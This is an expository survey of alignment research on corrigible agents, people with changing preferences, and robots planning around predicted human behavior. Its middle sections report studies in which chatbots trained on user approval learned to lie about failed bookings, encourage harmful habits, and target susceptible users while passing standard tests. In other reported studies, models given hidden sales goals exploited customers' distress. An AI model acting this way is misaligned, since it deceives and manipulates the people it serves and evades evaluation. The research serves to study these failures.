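If a robot gets a reward for waiting for a person's decision, whatever that decision is, misjudging the person no longer affects whether it waits. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) develops this approach for corrigible agents, which accept correction and shutdown. The agent's score has five parts: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. These are weighted so that no task reward can make up for failing to wait.

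In one round, an agent that exactly maximizes this score always waits, no matter what the person knows or how often they are wrong. In the running example, it would wait even for someone who was wrong 90 percent of the time, although waiting would then be worth −0.28 and switching itself off would be worth 0.

A real system would have to learn the score and would plan imperfectly. Nayebi's bound for one round is

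P(failure) ≤ C·(ε_plan + 4·ε_model)

where ε_plan is the score lost to imperfect planning, ε_model is the largest error in the learned score, and C is smaller when the gaps between the weights are larger. Suppose task rewards lie between −2 and 2, any irreversible effect incurs a full penalty of 1, and the weights are 30, 16, 15, 14 and 1. C is then about 0.27. With perfect planning and a largest error of 0.05, the probability of failure is at most about 5 percent. But total scores can range from −77 to 47, and the learned score has to be within 0.05 of the true one for every possible course of events. Accuracy on average is not enough.

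Failure here means that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or causes an avoidable irreversible effect. It does not include asking permission for something harmful and receiving it, so the bound needs no assumption about human rationality. In Nayebi's counterexample, the action is worth −2, switching off is worth −1 and the overseer approves everything, so the result is −2 every time even though the agent is perfectly corrigible.

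A separate theorem guarantees that the average task reward is at least 0, but this guarantee does depend on the human. The overseer must be vigilant, which means always switching the agent off when the action is worth less on average than shutdown, given what the overseer knows. Shutdown must also be worth at least 0 on average.

Vigilance rules out mistaken approvals but not mistaken shutdowns. In the running example, an overseer who blocks everything is vigilant, but waiting for them is worth 0. An overseer who recognizes harmful actions but approves one in ten of them is not vigilant, even though waiting for a person with an error rate of 0.1 is worth 0.68. A designer relying on the theorem therefore needs evidence that overseers don't approve requests out of habit, and a low overall error rate doesn't provide it.

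Nayebi extends both results to many rounds, but the extensions are much weaker. The proof requires the gaps between weights to outweigh anything that could happen in later rounds. Without clipping the rewards, this is possible only if the discount factor γ is below 1/3, or lower still when irreversible effects can incur smaller penalties. Clipping only the task reward wouldn't make it possible at γ = 0.5 or above, because the later safety rewards also count. The limit on failure grows quickly with the number of rounds. At γ = 0.3, the limit for ten rounds is about 73,000 times the limit for one.

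Besides vigilance, the guarantee of benefit over many rounds requires every round without a failure to be worth at least the maximum task reward on average. No round can be worth more than the maximum, so each must earn exactly that amount. The formula then allows no error in the learned score or the planning.

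## People whose preferences and behavior change

Most of the guarantees so far assume that a person has a fixed goal and always pursues it in the same way. Real people depart from this assumption in three ways. They may still be learning what they like or how to get it, so their behavior changes while their goal stays the same. Their preferences may change for reasons unrelated to the machine. The machine may also change their preferences, in which case a system rewarded for satisfying people can also earn reward by making them easier to satisfy.

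### People who are still learning

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* studies a robot that helps someone find the best of four options over 50 rounds. In each round, the person asks for an option, the robot decides which one to provide, and the person sees whether it gives 1 point or nothing. Each option has a fixed chance of giving a point, unknown to both at the start. The robot never sees the points, so it has to learn from the person's requests.

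If the person already knows the best option and only occasionally requests another by mistake, the robot can easily help by providing whatever they have requested most often. Its expected losses then stay below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. If the person is still learning which option is best, the same robot can get stuck providing a worse one. Suppose a familiar café satisfies the person half the time and a new restaurant would satisfy them 80 percent of the time, but their first meal at the restaurant is bad. They go back to asking for the café, the robot soon provides nothing else, and neither finds out that the restaurant is better.

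The person might have made this mistake alone, but a robot that accounts for the person's learning can correct it by occasionally sending them back to the restaurant. The paper proves that this works if the person most often asks for the option with the best average so far. The robot has to keep retrying every option at longer and longer intervals, and the share of rounds it spends on worse options then falls to zero.

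The researchers trained one robot for each of six kinds of simulated person, then paired every robot with every kind:

- A greedy person picks the option with the best average so far, except for a random choice 10 percent of the time.
- A win-stay person repeats an option that has just paid and switches at random after one that hasn't.
- A Thompson person picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far.
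- A credible-limit person favors options that might turn out to be very good, with some noise. Psychologists have used this strategy as a model of human behavior.
- A Gittins person follows a strategy that is optimal for an endless version of the game with discounting.
- An informed person knows the payment rates from the start and makes random choices 10 percent of the time.

The table shows how many points each robot added or removed, compared with the person playing alone.

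| Actual person | Robot assumes greedy | Win-stay | Thompson | Credible-limit | Gittins | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | +2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay | +0.94 | +3.75 | +0.80 | +0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson | +0.33 | +0.66 | +0.60 | +0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Credible-limit | +1.76 | −1.19 | +2.51 | +2.43 | +0.74 | +1.28 |
| Gittins | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
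| Informed | +0.24 | +1.17 | +1.24 | +1.28 | −3.09 | +1.46 |

The robot that ignored learning, in the last column, was worse than no robot for four of the five kinds of learner. Assuming the wrong kind of learning usually did less damage, but greedy people benefited only from the robot designed for them. That robot was also the safest choice overall, since it helped everyone except Gittins people, who play so well alone that no robot helped them. Even the robot designed for Gittins people left them 0.71 points worse off, because it was imperfectly trained. A robot that granted every request would have left their results unchanged.

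Win-stay people gained the most from the robot's help, although their strategy is poor. Alone, they waste a fixed share of their rounds however long they play. But their next request reveals whether the last option gave a reward, so a robot that models the strategy correctly can infer every reward. With its help, they finished 3.5 points short of someone who always had the best option, close to the 3.2-point shortfall of the best unassisted strategy. So a person who learns well alone is not necessarily the easiest to help.

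Mistaking a learner for someone who already knows the payment rates also harms the estimates of a system that only watches. After five choices, an observer that made this mistake had a worse estimate of the rates than its initial guess for three of the five kinds of learner. All of these people were simulated, so the results don't show which row of the table real people resemble.

### What a learner's choices reveal

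*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines what an observer can infer about a goal that someone is still learning to pursue. This depends on what the observer can assume about the learner.

Suppose the observer knows only that the person's average regret vanishes, where regret is the reward they lose by not always choosing the best option. The observer can then find the best option by predicting that the person's last choice was the right one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the person's total regret after T rounds is at most f(T), the observer's total regret is at most

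1 + f(T)

The observer repeats the person's choices one round late, so it loses extra points only on its first guess. If f(T) is √T, it loses at most 101 points over 10,000 rounds, or about 0.01 per round. When the right choice depends on the state of the world, the observer repeats the person's last choice in the same state and loses at most 1 extra point per state.

A person can have no regret without ever revealing how the options other than the best one compare. A system that books restaurants based on that person's choices can pick the right one while it is open, but may have no basis for choosing another if it closes.

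An observer can infer more if the person makes Boltzmann choices based on estimates that approach the true rewards. The observer counts how often the person picks each option and inverts the Boltzmann formula to estimate the difference in rewards. Suppose one restaurant is worth 1 point more than another and β = 1, but the diner can't tell them apart for the first 100 visits and chooses evenly. After that, the diner picks the better one 73 percent of the time. The estimated difference will typically be about 0.89 points after 1,000 visits and 0.99 after 10,000, because the uninformed visits make up a shrinking share of the data.

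The paper proves that the average error shrinks in this way whenever the learner's own estimates improve fast enough. But the bound divides by the probability of the option the learner is least likely to choose, so it allows large errors about rare choices. It is still a conjecture that an observer can also match the learner's eventual choice probabilities at a similar rate.

### When the goal changes

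These methods need the preferences being learned to stay fixed. If a diner prefers one restaurant by one point for a year and the other by one point the next year, they pick the first restaurant 73 percent of the time in the first year and 27 percent in the second. A system that combines the two years infers that the diner is indifferent, much as it would if it had pooled two people who disagreed.

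Giving more weight to recent choices would fix the estimate. It would not tell a machine what to do when one person's earlier and later preferences conflict, especially if the machine can affect the later ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe such cases with a dynamic-reward model. It adds a second variable, θ, to the state of the world s. This is the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action a can change both:

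T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

is the probability of moving to world state s′ and cognitive state θ′. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), which also scores actions taken while the person is in some other cognitive state. The model can therefore represent someone who objects now to what they would happily accept after manipulation.

In the paper's running example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Seeing them makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and he returns to his natural state if the system does nothing. Bob scores each action as follows.

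| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system adds up the rewards that Bob would report at each moment. Doing nothing for two steps earns 20 points. Showing him conspiracy theories twice earns −100 from natural Bob and then 100 from the conspiracy theorist he becomes, totaling 0. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30 and showing conspiracy theories earns 100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert Bob, although natural Bob would score three steps of conspiracy theories at −300.

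No policy is best for both versions of Bob, so someone has to decide which version's scores count. Carroll and colleagues argue that the scores alone are not enough to make this decision. They describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer that can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana doesn't want nudges, but a nudge energizes her, and energized Diana wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her scores are identical to Bob's. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but would approve of nudging Diana, and a rule based only on the scores cannot treat the two cases differently.

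### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. They test the rules on several examples, including one adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a man has always wanted to be a poet but would pursue poetry only if an AI encouraged him, and he would hate the life once he had it.

| Rule | Who judges each action | Does the system convert Bob? | Does it push Derek into poetry? | Main cost |
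|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that moment | Yes, over three or more steps | No | Pays the system to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Yes, even over one step | Yes | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person as they are at the start | No | Yes | Locks in the starting preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | No | Yes | Gives up on helping people improve on that course |
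| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | No | No | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person at that moment, with no later steps counted | No | Yes | Makes the system less capable and blind to delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | The designer must know which version is right |
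| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | No | No | Often allows only inaction |

Existing methods resemble the riskier rules. Recommender systems that maximize total clicks are close to real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. The usual form of RLHF, in which people judge responses after reading them, is close to final reward, so it rewards a chatbot for winning the rater over by flattery or by hiding information.

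Learning a reward once and then maximizing it resembles the initial reward objective. The system can still have a reason to influence people, even though their later opinions don't count. In Derek's case, his initial preferences favor poetry, so the system pushes him into a life that he then scores at −10 per step. The rule can also prevent legitimate changes of mind. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he somehow returns to his natural state, it will convert him again. Retraining the system on Bob's current preferences may not help, because he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

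ParetoUD sets two conditions on a policy. Every version of the person must do at least as well under it, by their own scores, as if the system did nothing. And no other policy that meets this condition may be better for one version without being worse for another. Over ten steps, natural Bob scores inaction at 100 points and loses 110 for every conspiracy theory, so the rule forbids even one. It also forbids the trainer from ever nudging Diana. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a rule like this leaves a system nothing to do, designers should ask whether to build it.

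Changing how far ahead a system plans is not a reliable alternative. Carroll and colleagues prove that if a permanent change in the person would raise the long-run average reward, optimizing real-time reward over a long enough horizon always leads to influence. A shorter horizon removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait raises a reader's immediate engagement but erodes their trust later, so a system that considers only the next click will use it, while one that looks further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

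### Should earlier or later preferences count?

Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and order fast food. One could side with the earlier Alice, who gave the instruction because she expected to be tempted, or with the later Alice, who has the right to change her mind and will be the one eating.

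A common argument for giving later preferences more weight than earlier ones is that people's judgments improve with experience. But suppose the assistant had learned to soothe Alice's worries about her health because this pleased her more than encouragement to eat well. Alice ends up content with her diet, which would horrify her earlier self. Her later approval is poor evidence that the assistant served her well, because the assistant produced it. This suggests asking how a preference arose instead of when, but philosophers have not agreed on which changes are legitimate.

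Another reply is to have each version of a person score the outcomes, then add up the scores. This requires a common scale on which 100 points mean the same to natural Bob as to Bob the conspiracy theorist. It also gives each version a reason to exaggerate. If natural Bob knew how the system worked, he could prevent his conversion by scoring conspiracy theories at −10,000, and the conspiracy theorist could respond by giving them an even larger positive score. Some philosophers consider it inherently irrational for preferences to change, which would cast doubt on the scores of at least one version of Bob, but others disagree.

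A third approach appeals to what Alice would want if she were fully informed, calm and impartial. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a machine could use this standard. Nobody can put Alice in that condition and ask her, and inferring her answer from her actual behavior would take an accurate model of all her biases. Even a system that had the right answer could, in pursuing it, change Alice into someone who rejects it, as Derek's case shows.

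Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that any description of human values becomes inadequate once it stops updating, because AI systems change the world it was meant for. He gives the example of an assistant that gains users' trust because trusting users are easier to assist, until they agree to things they would otherwise have refused. The example also counts against simple updating, because a system that updates on the approval of people it has influenced will treat that approval as confirmation, as it would with Bob. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on the dynamic-reward model, also concludes that alignment has no definite meaning until someone decides which of a person's changing preferences should count.

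The dispute is partly about what counts as a change of preference. Someone who declines breakfast because they have just eaten hasn't stopped liking breakfast, and someone who gives up a food after learning that it is unhealthy may value health as much as before. A designer could handle beliefs separately and judge each action by what the person would think of it if their beliefs were true, so that the AI would get no reward for deceiving them. Current reward learning can't reliably separate preferences from beliefs and moods, so the dynamic-reward model combines them in θ.

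Carroll and colleagues expect that no rule will be best in every case. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change, usually in ways that everyone finds acceptable, without first resolving the philosophical questions.

### Chatbots that learned to manipulate

Some of the incentives in Bob's example also appear when researchers train language models on users' approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate 128,000 opening situations of four kinds. In each kind, some harmful response could earn a better rating.

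- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for harmful habits such as drug use. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed but the user couldn't see this. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made them more likely to try it.
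- In political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with any view, however extreme.

The original model had almost never behaved badly, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The advice conversations come closest to Bob's example. The simulated users enjoyed the harmful activity once they tried it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot gained by changing their behavior. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic. In the therapy conversations, the chatbot only had to find out what users already wanted to hear.

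Most real users would not reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so the researchers repeated the therapy training with a mixed population in which only some users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The background descriptions of these susceptible users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied that they were independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful habits, while behaving properly with everyone else. This also happened when the susceptible users were not described as gullible, as long as something in the conversation distinguished them.

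Suppose that 98 percent of users give a thumbs-up only to sound advice, and the other 2 percent only to responses that encourage their bad habits. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice pleases 98 percent of users, but one that tells the two groups apart and gives each what it likes pleases them all. Training for approval therefore favors the second chatbot, however small the minority is, as long as the minority appears often enough for the pattern to be learned in training.

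Adding standard safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harm, even when they made up 75 percent of the data. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking conversations it led to a subtler problem, where the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged people from making them.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. When 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original because the tests contained nothing to trigger the behavior. Adding safety examples improved the scores but left the harmful behavior in place. When the researchers had a trained model write private reasoning before replying, the reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so reading it would not necessarily expose the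 problem.

These experiments covered conversations of one or two turns. The researchers also tried training over up to ten turns, but the training was too unstable to produce much more harm. The results therefore show that chatbots can learn to exploit susceptible people, but not that they can learn to reshape someone's preferences over months.

### Evidence from deployed chatbots and real people

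Paid raters are harder to target than users, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. A deployed chatbot can collect a lot of information about its users from conversation and memory. In its account of the sycophantic GPT‑4o update, OpenAI reported that memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

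Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead the user to act against their values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user.

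In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received thumbs-up more often than average. Some users later regretted what they had done, including people who had sent personal messages that Claude wrote for them and then felt that the words weren't their own. Training a chatbot on these users' immediate ratings would have pushed it in the opposite direction from training on their later judgments. The study is observational, so it can't show that training on ratings caused the behavior, and the high ratings might partly reflect a genuine wish to defer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses, and it sometimes preferred the riskier response.

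In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots exploit vulnerable people when a business gives them a motive. They gave 15 models a hidden sales goal in 540 everyday situations. In one, an airline customer could take either a $420 refund or a $150 voucher and mentioned that money was extremely tight. Without a sales goal, the model always recommended the refund. When instructed to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

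Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money problems to do so. The fifteenth, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the goal in about 2 percent of replies or fewer. Among the nine open models, the share of replies that pushed the goal's option rose from 14 percent without the goal to 54 percent with it. The goal increased the use of a customer's situation as leverage by 10.4 percentage points more when money was tight than when it was not, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were slightly less exposed than those who claimed to know it well.

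These models were following instructions and had not learned the tactic from feedback. But the experiment shows that many models can already recognize and exploit a person's vulnerability, so training on approval would only need to reward a skill they have.

Such tactics can also work on real people. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4o advised participants while pursuing a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the adviser as helpful. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India on questions of public policy, finance and health. How often a model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how well it manipulated people, so counting such tactics in transcripts is a poor measure of the harm.

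The tactics are also hard to detect. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors that told exploitative sales pitches from ordinary ones with 79 percent accuracy using only the reply, while general-purpose language models averaged at most 62 percent. The trained detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data.

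## Robots that plan around predicted human reactions

A robot that shares a road or a room with people also influences what they do, though usually only for the next few seconds. Its model of human behavior predicts where people will be at each moment, a planner searches for a path that avoids those positions, and a safety certificate gives an upper bound on the probability that the path leads to harm.

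An error in the human model carries through to the safety certificate because each stage relies on the previous stage's output being correct. The robot may hit someone who does something outside a prediction that is too narrow, or find no acceptable path if the prediction is too wide.

### A car that expects other drivers to yield

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, set out the method behind the merging car that Dragan describes. If x is the current state of the road and u_R is the car's plan, the car picks the plan that maximizes

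R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

where R_R is the car's reward and u_H*(x, u_R) is the driver's best response to the plan. The car that Sadigh and colleagues designed merges in front of the driver, because it predicts that the driver will brake. The same calculation produced tactics that nobody had programmed, such as backing up slightly at an intersection to get another driver to go first. A user study suggested that the car could change how real people drove.

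Suppose a self-driving car merges 10 meters ahead of a driver who is going 5 meters per second faster, and then holds its speed. If the driver immediately brakes at 2 m/s², the gap shrinks to 3.75 meters before the speeds match. If the driver brakes just as hard but a second later, they hit the car. The car's model of what the driver wants may still have been correct, since a driver who glances at a phone for a second also wants to avoid a crash.

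A heavier penalty for collisions would not make this car more careful, because its model assumes the driver always responds optimally. If a collision loses 1,000 points and merging in front of the driver gains 1, the car should merge only if the chance that the driver fails to brake is below about 1 in 1,000. The model sets that chance to zero, so the penalty doesn't affect the car's decision. Replanning after every step helps only while the car can still avoid a collision.

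### The frozen-robot problem

The opposite approach is to guard against everything a person could do. Someone who walks at 1 meter per second could be anywhere within 3 meters after three seconds. In a crowd with 0.55 people per square meter, about 16 people could reach any given spot in that time, so a robot that enters only places certain to be empty can't go anywhere.

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how a planner guiding a robot through a crowd can judge every path forward unsafe once the surroundings become complex enough, so that the robot stops or makes unnecessary evasive moves. The paper argues that this happens because the robot predicts people's movements independently of its own, and that uncertainty about each person's movements has little to do with it. A dense crowd may have no gap wide enough for a robot until someone steps aside, so even perfect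 predictions of how people would walk without the robot could leave it stuck.

Experiments in real crowds support this diagnosis. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, a planner that expected people to cooperate did about as well as human operators at densities near one person per square meter. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and a simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square meter. Ignoring people's reactions therefore made the robot less safe as well as less efficient. But a robot that counts on cooperation makes the same kind of assumption as the merging car, so it needs a way to detect when that assumption no longer holds.

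### Lowering confidence when predictions fail

The quadcopter planner that Fisac and colleagues built uses β for this purpose. A wrong but constant β often does little harm when a system only infers rewards, but here β determines how widely the predictions spread. The planner keeps a probability b(β) for each of about ten values of β and repeats five steps:

1. It measures how the person moved and works out which action u they took in state x.
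2. It updates the probability of each β with Bayes' rule, b′(β) = P(u | x; β)·b(β) / Σ_β̂ P(u | x; β̂)·b(β̂), where P is the Boltzmann formula.
3. It moves these probabilities slightly toward equality, so that older observations gradually lose weight.
4. It predicts the person's position at each future moment, averaging over the values of β.
5. It rejects candidate paths that are too likely to cause a collision, starts along the best remaining one and observes the person again.

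Suppose the action the planner expects is worth 2 points more to the person than the only alternative, and β is equally likely to be 2 or 0.1. The probability of the unexpected action is 1/(1 + e⁴), or 0.018, if β = 2 and 1/(1 + e^0.2), or 0.45, if β = 0.1. The planner therefore starts by giving it a probability of 0.23. If the person takes the unexpected action, the probability that β = 0.1 rises to

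0.45 / (0.45 + 0.018) = 0.96

and the predicted chance of another unexpected action rises to 0.43. Leaving out the third step, it would take six expected actions in a row to make β = 2 the more probable value again. This caution is useful, since a person who has just departed from the model may well do so again.

The third step prevents a long run of good predictions from making the planner too slow to react. If a person took ten expected actions and then an unexpected one, a planner without this step would raise its predicted chance that the next action would be unexpected only from 2 percent to 5 percent. If the planner moved its probabilities a tenth of the way toward equality before each new action, that chance would rise from 6 percent to 33 percent.

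### What the quadcopter's certificate promises

For each planned position x_R, let H(x_R) be the set of places where the person could collide with the quadcopter, allowing for the farthest that wind and inertia can push it off its path. Then, at any future moment τ,

P(collision at τ) ≤ P(x_H at τ is in H(x_R at τ))

where x_H is the person's position and the human model supplies the right side.

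To plan in real time, the quadcopter treats the risk at a path's most dangerous moment as the risk of the whole path. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic. If a path has a 0.9 percent risk at each of five moments, each from a different route the person might take, the total risk is 4.5 percent, but the planner computes 0.9 percent and accepts the path. They argue that frequent replanning makes up for the difference, because the quadcopter never has to follow a path to the end.

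The planner was tested by replaying 48 recorded walks by 16 people around a simulated quadcopter. When people stepped around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive planner almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal faster than planners with a fixed β of 0.05 or 10, which came closer to people. When people walked to a goal missing from the model, all three planners kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

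This method can't protect people from the first unexpected action. In the example, a planner that had grown confident gave that action a probability of 2 to 6 percent before it happened, so it would give correspondingly little weight to collisions that depended on it. The quadcopter flies at 0.25 meters per second and people walk at about 1 meter per second, so it may not be able to move away in time after someone nearby turns toward it.

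Some behavior also fits no value of β. At β = 0 the model predicts random steps, but someone walking to an unknown goal keeps going in the same "wrong" direction. In the two-action example, even at β = 0.1, six unexpected actions in a row have a probability of only 0.8 percent. If those six steps were the only way to reach a certain spot, the planner could treat the spot as safe while the person was walking toward it. New observations would correct the prediction as the person got closer, but perhaps not soon enough.

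### Certificates against any human motion

Worst-case reachability analysis treats the encounter as a game in which the person tries to cause a collision and the robot tries to prevent one, so it doesn't need to predict what the person will choose. The backward reachable set contains every situation from which the person could force a collision within a fixed time, whatever the robot does. A safety monitor lets the planner control the robot until it reaches the edge of this set, then takes over and steers it away.

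The guarantee covers drivers who are distracted, irrational or hostile. It depends on correct limits on how fast people can accelerate and turn, an accurate model of how both vehicles move, and accurate sensing. Enforcing it also rules out much ordinary driving. In the merging example, a driver who can accelerate as hard as the car can always close the 10-meter gap, so the monitor would forbid the merge even if nearly every driver would brake.

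*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) reduces this caution when a driver seems to be cooperating. Its human model has two roles. A follower responds to the robot's plan, like the driver in Sadigh's model, while a leader expects the robot to respond to the driver's plan. The monitor uses observations of the driver to update the probability of each combination of role and β. It then discards very improbable maneuvers and computes the backward reachable set for the remaining range of acceleration and steering. If neither role explains the driver's behavior, β falls, nearly all maneuvers become plausible, and the monitor goes back to guarding against them all.

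The researchers compared this adaptive monitor with the worst-case one using three kinds of simulated driver, with 20 encounters per kind in each scenario. The table shows the average number of time steps in which each monitor overrode the planner.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, worst-case | Roundabout, adaptive | Highway, worst-case | Highway, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model exactly | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
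| Follows the model with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted, with constant speed and steering commands | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

Neither monitor allowed a collision. A version that inferred the driver's role but not β collided with distracted drivers in 25 percent of the roundabout encounters, because it relied on its model even when the driver wasn't reacting. A version that inferred β but assumed that drivers ignore the robot was safe, but it overrode the planner 24.7 times with cooperative drivers, slightly more than the worst-case monitor. Under that assumption, a driver who makes room appears irrational, so this version became cautious when caution was least needed.

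Twenty encounters without a collision are statistically compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14 percent. None of the simulated drivers cooperated at first and then stopped cooperating, which is when a monitor that has relaxed its restrictions is most vulnerable. Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between real drivers. The adaptive monitor flagged fewer of them as unsafe than the worst-case monitor did, but real drivers still accepted risks that the adaptive monitor would have prevented. Neither driver in a replay can react to the monitor's decisions, so this comparison measures caution more than safety.

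### Updating the danger zone during a drive

Computing a reachable set can take too long to repeat whenever β changes. Tian and colleagues computed a collection of sets in advance and looked up the closest fit. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) instead trained a neural network that returns the set in about 0.004 seconds for any confidence level and range of human controls.

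One method computes a forward reachable set, which contains every position the other driver could reach within three seconds, given a range of acceleration and steering. The range comes from Trajectron++, a learned predictor of traffic. When the driver does something the predictor considered unlikely, β, a measure of confidence in the predictor, falls and the range widens.

In one recorded scene, a driver makes a U-turn from the far right lane while a self-driving car approaches at 21 meters per second. With confidence updates, the car detects the danger 52 meters before the stop line and brakes gently to a halt. Without them, it detects the danger at 10 meters and crashes, because it needs about 22 meters to stop even with full braking. In another scene, a driver runs a stop sign. Without confidence updates, the car detects this at 6 meters instead of 48 and crashes again.

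These two scenes show what the method can do, but Nakamura and Bansal adjusted the lowest β by hand until the car was safe in both. They also limited each control to the middle 7.5 percent of its predicted distribution, because a wider range can make the car overly cautious. At the lowest β, the range becomes almost six times as wide but still contains only about 41 percent of the original distribution. The resulting set gives an earlier warning but does not guarantee that the driver will stay inside it.

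### A safety margin from past errors

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee without a correct human model. A designer might record 99 people walking and measure, for each, the largest distance between their predicted and actual positions. To be right 90 percent of the time, the designer sets the safety radius at the 90th smallest of these errors. The next person's error is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 percent chance of being within the radius. With N recorded walks and an allowed failure rate of α, the radius is the error in position

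⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

from the smallest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The robot then stays at least that much farther than its usual safe distance from the predicted path.

A poor human model makes the radius larger but leaves the coverage the same. But that coverage is guaranteed only on average over everyone the robot meets. If a tenth of those people are children and the predictor fails for every child, a radius that covers only the adults can still achieve 90 percent coverage.

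The proof also assumes that the walks are exchangeable, meaning that the new walk could just as well have been any of the recorded ones. The robot's own behavior can make this false. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car but might not if the car sped up. A new safety radius changes the car's plan, the new plan changes how pedestrians move, and their new movements may require a different radius.

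Adding a safety margin can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) construct a machine whose controls work in the opposite direction from its model. The steady command used during calibration always keeps the machine safe. A new controller then adds a margin based on the measured errors, so it pushes harder in the direction that is safe according to its model, and this drives the machine out of the safe region. The error here concerns the machine's own motion, but human reactions could have a similar effect if a car left a larger gap for safety and other drivers cut into it.

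### Calibrating again after each change

One response is to recalibrate while the robot uses the new plan. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) run the robot with the current radius, record how others respond, compute a new radius, and repeat until the radius stops changing. They prove that this process converges if any change in the radius changes the resulting prediction errors by a smaller amount. The coverage guarantee applies once the radius has stopped changing.

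Two simulations tested the method with vehicles crossing each other's paths. The first had two vehicles, only one of which used a conformal margin, and the second had three, all of which used one. The method allowed 15 percent of positions to fall outside the predicted region in the first test and 10 percent in the second.

| Method | Two vehicles: outside the region | Two vehicles: collisions | Two vehicles: successful trips | Three vehicles: outside the region | Three vehicles: collisions | Three vehicles: successful trips |
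|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | – | 43% | 57% | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Calibrated repeatedly | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
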